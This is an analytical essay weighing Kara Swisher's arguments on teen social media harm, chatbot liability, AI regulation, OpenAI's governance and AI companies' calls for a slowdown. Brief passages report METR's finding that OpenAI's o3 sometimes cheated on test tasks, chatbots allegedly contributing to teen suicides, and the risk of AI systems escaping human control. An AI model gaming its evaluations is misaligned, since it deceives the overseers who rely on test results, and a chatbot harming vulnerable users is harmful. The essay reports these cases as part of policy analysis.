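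The California jury had to decide what happened to one person. Swisher told Wolf that "legions of young girls" had lost self-esteem "directly due to social media", which is a claim about a population and needs a different kind of evidence.

The study closest to her claim gives it little support. Patti Valkenburg and colleagues (2021) questioned 387 Dutch teenagers six times a day for three weeks about their social media use and how they felt about themselves. Social media use had little or no effect on self-esteem for 88 percent of them, lowered it for 8 percent and raised it for 4 percent. The method detects changes over a few hours well, but it would miss damage that built up over years.

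Larger surveys show a link, though its size depends on what the researchers count. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and others objected that this lumped boys with girls, and television with Instagram. Looking only at girls and social media, they found correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2 to 4 percent of the variation. Neither analysis shows whether social media makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls spend more time on it.

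Experiments and natural experiments deal with that problem better. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid thousands of adults to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Instagram improved their emotional state by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the gain came mainly from women under 25. Neither study included 13-year-old girls or isolated self-esteem.

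In Meta's internal research, which leaked in 2021, 32 percent of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. That is a reason for concern, but the figure is based on what the girls believed was the cause.

Overall, the evidence suggests that social media does a little harm on average and more to a minority, among whom girls and young women are probably overrepresented. Even a small minority of American girls is many people. But no one has shown that social media "directly" caused a significant fall in girls' self-esteem generally, and such a fall could have several causes.

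### A ban for under-16s

Since December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty. When CNN's Dana Bash asked Swisher about the law weeks later, she said it went "rather far" and that critics had legitimate points, including the difficulty of checking ages. She said children would find a way around it, as they do with cigarettes and alcohol, but that society still sets a drinking age. She ultimately favored the law, saying that because Congress had passed nothing, she and Galloway were more inclined to "just ban it".

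Swisher prefers a ban to continued inaction, and she offered it as an experiment ("Let's see how that goes"). She still sounded reluctant in March, when Galloway said on Pivot that nobody under 18 should be on the platforms and she answered, "I hate to say that, but this is where we are." She has also changed her mind about whether children and young teenagers should have phones, according to the Clinton Foundation's *AI Is Not Your Therapist with Kara Swisher*.

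Her comparison with alcohol answers the point about evasion well enough, since a rule that many children break can still reduce use, but it doesn't address the burden on everyone else. A shop can glance at a customer's face, but a platform has to check the age of every user, including adults, which was Joe Mullin's objection to the KIDS Act. Unlike buying alcohol, using social media also involves teenagers' First Amendment rights. American courts have blocked several state laws that restrict minors' access to social media, although in November 2025 an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14 while the case continued.

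The research doesn't settle whether children should be banned from social media. If the harm falls mostly on a minority, a ban would also cut off many children who were doing fine, including isolated ones who find friends online. Limits on autoplay, notifications and contact from strangers would be a narrower response. Swisher argues that Congress had years to pass such limits and didn't.

### Chatbots and the therapist's rules

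Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that autumn. Swisher interviewed Garcia and one of her lawyers that December in *Did a Chatbot Cause Her Son’s Death?* (2024), an episode of the podcast On with Kara Swisher, and told CNN in 2026 that she had been interviewing other parents too. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that hers was the first American lawsuit to blame an AI company for a wrongful death by suicide.

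Swisher told CNN that AI companies "don't actually" have Section 230 protection. She is probably right, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said the same about generative AI. But she is more certain than the court rulings justify. Garcia's suit against Character.AI didn't test Section 230, because the company's main defense was the First Amendment. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of the suit and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech. The free speech group FIRE called her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. No higher court reviewed the ruling, because Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. A company could still argue that Section 230 protects it when its chatbot repeats a web page word for word, because the chatbot is passing on someone else's information.

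Companies without Section 230 immunity still have strong defenses. A family suing over a suicide has to prove that the chatbot contributed to it, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's suicide. It also remains unsettled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

Swisher proposed that an AI giving advice on someone's mental health "should have the same rules around you as a therapist does". She added that therapists can be arrested, and extended the idea to lawyers and financial advisers.

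Some of a therapist's obligations would transfer easily to a chatbot company. It could keep conversations confidential, respond properly when a user talks about suicide, and pay damages for careless treatment. Licensing is harder to transfer because it assumes a person who has trained under supervision and can lose the right to practice. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025. California took a lighter approach, requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and creating a right to sue operators who break the law.

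It is hard to decide when a therapist's professional rules should apply to a chatbot. A therapist offers treatment, usually for a fee, and the patient knows it. A general chatbot may get a question about homework and, ten minutes later, one about despair. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, which the company doesn't sell as therapy. If the full professional rules applied to any advice about mental health, cautious companies would refuse to discuss the subject, even with people who can't afford a therapist. Swisher's standard works best for products that present themselves as therapists or companions. For other chatbots, a duty to recognize a crisis and direct the user to human help would cover the worst cases without requiring a license for every conversation about mental health.

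## Her lessons from social media for AI law and AI companies' self-governance

The rules Swisher wants for chatbots are part of her wider argument that lawmakers should not repeat with AI the mistake they made with social media. She told Calcalist in spring 2026 that with social media "the ship has already sailed", and she blamed governments for not passing laws in time.

### The argument from social media

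Swisher argues that governments waited while social media companies grew, and that by the time the harm was obvious, the companies were too rich and well connected to restrain. In her view, the people who now run AI companies are similar, want money just as much, and have the president on their side. She also expects AI to change more than social media did. She concludes that lawmakers need to act before the AI industry is as entrenched as Facebook became.

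At a San Francisco festival in May 2025, Swisher said social media "did enough damage without being as big as AI is going to be" (The Singju Post, 2025). But in April 2026 she argued on her podcast that AI might be hitting a ceiling, partly because people were resisting it (Fore, 2026). Five months later, the heads of the leading AI companies were asking to slow down because their models were improving too fast for safety work to keep up.

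She has been consistent on politics. She said on The Bulwark's podcast in December 2025 that the tech chiefs' attitude was "give me everything and leave me alone", and she called Trump "coin-operated" in the Calcalist interview.

AI companies resemble social media companies only in part. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have sister businesses in social media or video. OpenAI and Anthropic started separately and earn most of their money from subscriptions and business customers, so they have had less reason than Facebook to maximize screen time. That difference may shrink, because OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026. Not every AI company has the president's protection, either. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift its limits on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

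Swisher also overstates what earlier laws would have prevented. She told Calcalist that the lack of regulation had led to today's "toxic polarization". A year earlier, at the festival, she had also blamed gerrymandering and Fox News, a more plausible account. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election and found no significant change in how polarized they were. Three months is too short to rule out a slow effect, but the result gives little reason to think regulating algorithms would have prevented the polarization.

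Waiting to regulate social media did harm, but it is not entirely too late. The verdicts against Meta and Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s both came about two decades after Facebook began.

Acting early also has a drawback. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that lawmakers can still change a technology while it is young but don't know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, changing it is difficult and expensive. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. This is a reason to start with rules that produce information, such as reporting requirements, and several of Swisher's proposals are of that kind.

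### What she proposes for AI

Her suggestions are spread over several interviews:

- In early 2024 she told Wolf that she wanted safety reports and disclosure of what data companies train on and where it comes from. She said much of this was in President Biden's executive order on AI.
- In the same interview she called for global decisions on AI, "like nuclear talks". She repeated this in May 2025 and said China should take part.
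- In January 2026 she added liability and the therapist's rules for chatbots.
- In the spring of 2026 she asked for institutions that bring together business leaders, academics, regulators and people who disagree with them. Asked what the government should do about AI, she began, "Not nationalize it."

Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Swisher overstated what it required, since it did not make them disclose their training data. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Swisher later called it "the softest little regulation" and thought it "too light in some ways".

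States have since enacted part of what she wanted. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training data.

The nuclear comparison is useful only in showing that rivals who distrust each other can still agree on limits. Governments own nuclear weapons and can bargain them away, but private companies own the leading AI models, and anyone with a copy of a model's files and enough hardware can run it. A treaty could more easily cover the large data centers where companies train new models. Swisher hasn't said what a treaty should limit.

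Her idea for mixed institutions came from a complaint about the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. She told Calcalist that its members were all businesspeople with ties to AI companies, with "no critic, no regulator" among them. She wants some friction "even if it slows progress". But the council only gives advice, and she doesn't say whether her institutions would also only advise or could stop a product. Institutions that companies can ignore would do little for her aims.

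### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. In it he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt, or override, them.

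Swisher told CNN three weeks later that the order "was a play not to regulate at all". She thought the industry was getting its reward for attending Trump's inauguration, and that the administration had no policy beyond "get out of our way". She also called the order "meaningless" because the states would fight back.

She was largely right about the law. A president can't repeal a state statute, and only Congress or a court can set one aside. Congress had already refused to do so in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But "meaningless" is too strong, since the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can deter a state legislature even when the legal case is weak.

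Her reading of the motive is harder to prove. People who want preemption can sincerely believe that one national standard is better than fifty, as many do about privacy. But there is still no national standard, and the president has shown little interest in one. When AI executives asked for rules in September 2026, Trump replied that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. His reply fits her account better than the order's stated purpose.

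The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections changed the prospects for preemption. In a December newsletter post titled *AI*, Parekh (2026) expected "a federal floor, not a ceiling", meaning a national minimum that states may exceed. A floor would leave California's laws standing, but Trump could still veto it.

### Why she would rather have Ted Cruz decide

The journalist Eric Newcomer's *I'd rather have Ted Cruz make decisions about AI* (2026), an April podcast interview with Swisher, takes its title from her preference for the Republican senator over the tech industry. She had explained the principle at the festival a year earlier, saying that AI's effects will depend on who writes the rules and that "citizens and their elected officials" should write them, not a "very small coterie" in San Francisco.

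Cruz is a useful example for Swisher's argument because she would hardly choose him for his politics. Texans can vote him out, a power the public does not have over the head of an AI company. Her argument is about who has the right to decide, so it holds even if Cruz knows less about AI than the people who build it.

Cruz's likely decisions are less reassuring. He supported the moratorium that the Senate rejected, and in September 2025 he introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. With him in charge, the industry might get most of what it wanted anyway. Swisher's account of Washington adds to this concern, because if the companies have bought the government, moving decisions there takes little power away from them. She can point to elections as the remedy, but they work slowly.

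### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI had a stronger safeguard than most companies. A nonprofit board controlled the business, owed its duty to humanity rather than investors, and could fire the chief executive. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

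Swisher discussed the crisis soon afterward with the former prosecutor Preet Bharara on a CAFE podcast. "AI is not stopping," she said. "There's too much money, too much power." On this reading, a company's internal safeguards last until they threaten enough people's money. Another explanation is that the board lost the staff's trust by giving them no convincing reason for the firing, and that a more skillful board might have won. But a safeguard is weak if it depends on a few directors handling a crisis well, so either explanation supports her case for outside rules.

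Newcomer asked Swisher whether she had been too close to Altman during the crisis, which she reported heavily through unnamed sources. In March 2024, Altman interviewed her on stage in San Francisco, an event that City Arts & Lectures' *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024) advertised days after her memoir came out. At the festival, she answered this kind of criticism by saying that she is friendly with the people she covers but not their friend, and that long relationships let her understand them better than reporters who rush in and out.

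That defense is reasonable but incomplete, since a reporter can misjudge someone without being a friend. Her view of Altman does seem to have hardened. One chapter of the Newcomer episode is titled "Sam Is a Pleaser. It Became Manipulation." After Musk lost his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in 2026, she told Calcalist that everyone involved had seemed "petty and small" and called them a "bunch of losers" running companies critical to humanity's future. The criticism is therefore more a reason to doubt her reporting of that week than to doubt her case against self-governance, which applies to Altman too.

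### When AI companies ask for rules

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI's Sam Altman joined him, and within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

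Washington was unmoved by the warnings, which PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described as "slamming into political intransigence". House Speaker Mike Johnson told the labs to slow themselves down. Vice President JD Vance said the companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks said the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of government approval.

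Sacks and Swisher agree about liability, but Swisher also wants "some basic regulation around safety". Her argument most clearly rules out Johnson's answer, because that answer leaves the decision with the companies. It also doesn't account for competition among them. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and an agreement among rivals to hold back their products could break antitrust law.

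Amodei published a more detailed plan at the end of November. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and impose a "speed limit" on AI that helps build its successor. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for such work. Parekh noted that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. The difference suggests that a company acting alone will do less than its own chief executive thinks every company should.

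Swisher had heard a tech company ask for regulation before AI companies did. In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the Washington Post that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability. Facebook then helped fight the antitrust bills that stalled in the Senate. In AI, Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A company can ask for regulation in general without committing to anything, so it is better to judge the company by which bills it supports.

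By that test, Anthropic's plan is more serious than Zuckerberg's article because it would restrict the company's main activity. Swisher tends to treat the industry as one bloc that wants the government out of its way, and the plan is evidence against that. But Amodei is asking for a law because he thinks voluntary restraint is not enough, which is consistent with her view of self-governance.

### Regulatory capture and China

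Critics suspect that the leading labs want regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect them from competitors. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic can't risk losing its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions is a poor sales pitch, so slowing down may simply suit the labs. Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day Amodei promoted his November plan. Share prices move for many reasons on any given day, but investors evidently did not see the plan as a disaster for the company. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported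 a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Amodei had answered the charge in August, during an argument with Sacks that Fortune (2026) covered. He said that whether regulation helps incumbents depends on what the rules are, and that Anthropic tries to propose ones that slow down the frontier companies. This is a fair reply for small firms, because a law can exempt them. It is less convincing for a firm trying to catch up with the leaders, because the rules would start to apply just as it became a threat to them. Swisher wants both early rules and more competition, but she hasn't said how she would reconcile them.

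At the festival Swisher accepted that competition with China matters but called it "an excuse for every single thing they do". She also told CNN that Trump had been right to identify China as the main rival, and his later retreat on chip sales worried her. The argument about China is stronger against some rules than others. Publishing a summary of training data would hardly delay an American lab, but the lab could lose a real lead by waiting 90 days between models unless Chinese labs accepted something similar. The international talks she wants therefore matter much more to a slowdown than to her other proposals.

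### People misusing AI, and AI beyond human control

Amodei wanted the slowdown because he fears that people could lose control of AI systems, a concern Swisher has mostly distanced herself from. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he said an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

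Swisher worries mainly about the people in control. She told Calcalist that AI was taking the spread of propaganda, antisemitism and racism "to entirely new levels", and that no one person should have Zuckerberg's power over public feeling. Her emphasis was the same in November 2026, when *Are Tech Billionaires Finally About to Face Accountability?* (Harwood, 2026) advertised a conversation with her about the dangers of a handful of executives holding enormous power with little oversight.

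Swisher said in 2025 that the "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, were "not quite right". When someone at a dinner told her that society was doomed unless she stopped Altman, she replied that this was the plot of *Terminator*. But minutes earlier she had told the audience that an AI asked to solve hunger without any rules would "kill half the human race, of course". That is close to a standard example in alignment research, of a system that reaches the goal it was given by means nobody wanted. Swisher thinks such a system needs "a bunch of rules". Alignment researchers would agree, but they don't yet know how to make a very capable system follow the rules reliably.

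The distinction affects which laws would help. Privacy law and lawsuits restrain companies and people, but they do less about a system that escapes control, because lawsuits come after the damage, which might be more than any company could pay for. Safety testing before release and an international agreement would address both dangers, so those parts of her program are useful even to people who think she underrates the risk of losing control.

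### Outside evaluators

AI companies let some outsiders test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have given access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In August 2024 both companies agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test new models before release, and Britain's equivalent institute has tested models from both.

These arrangements are better than a company's unsupported word, but under voluntary agreements the companies largely decide how much the testers see and for how long. In April 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes cheated on its test tasks. It also said it had little time to examine the model.

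Swisher would object that the companies chose to allow outside testing and can choose to stop. Facebook set a precedent in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. It said their data collection broke its privacy rules. Amodei's November plan would legally require outside testing, taking that choice away from Anthropic and its rivals.
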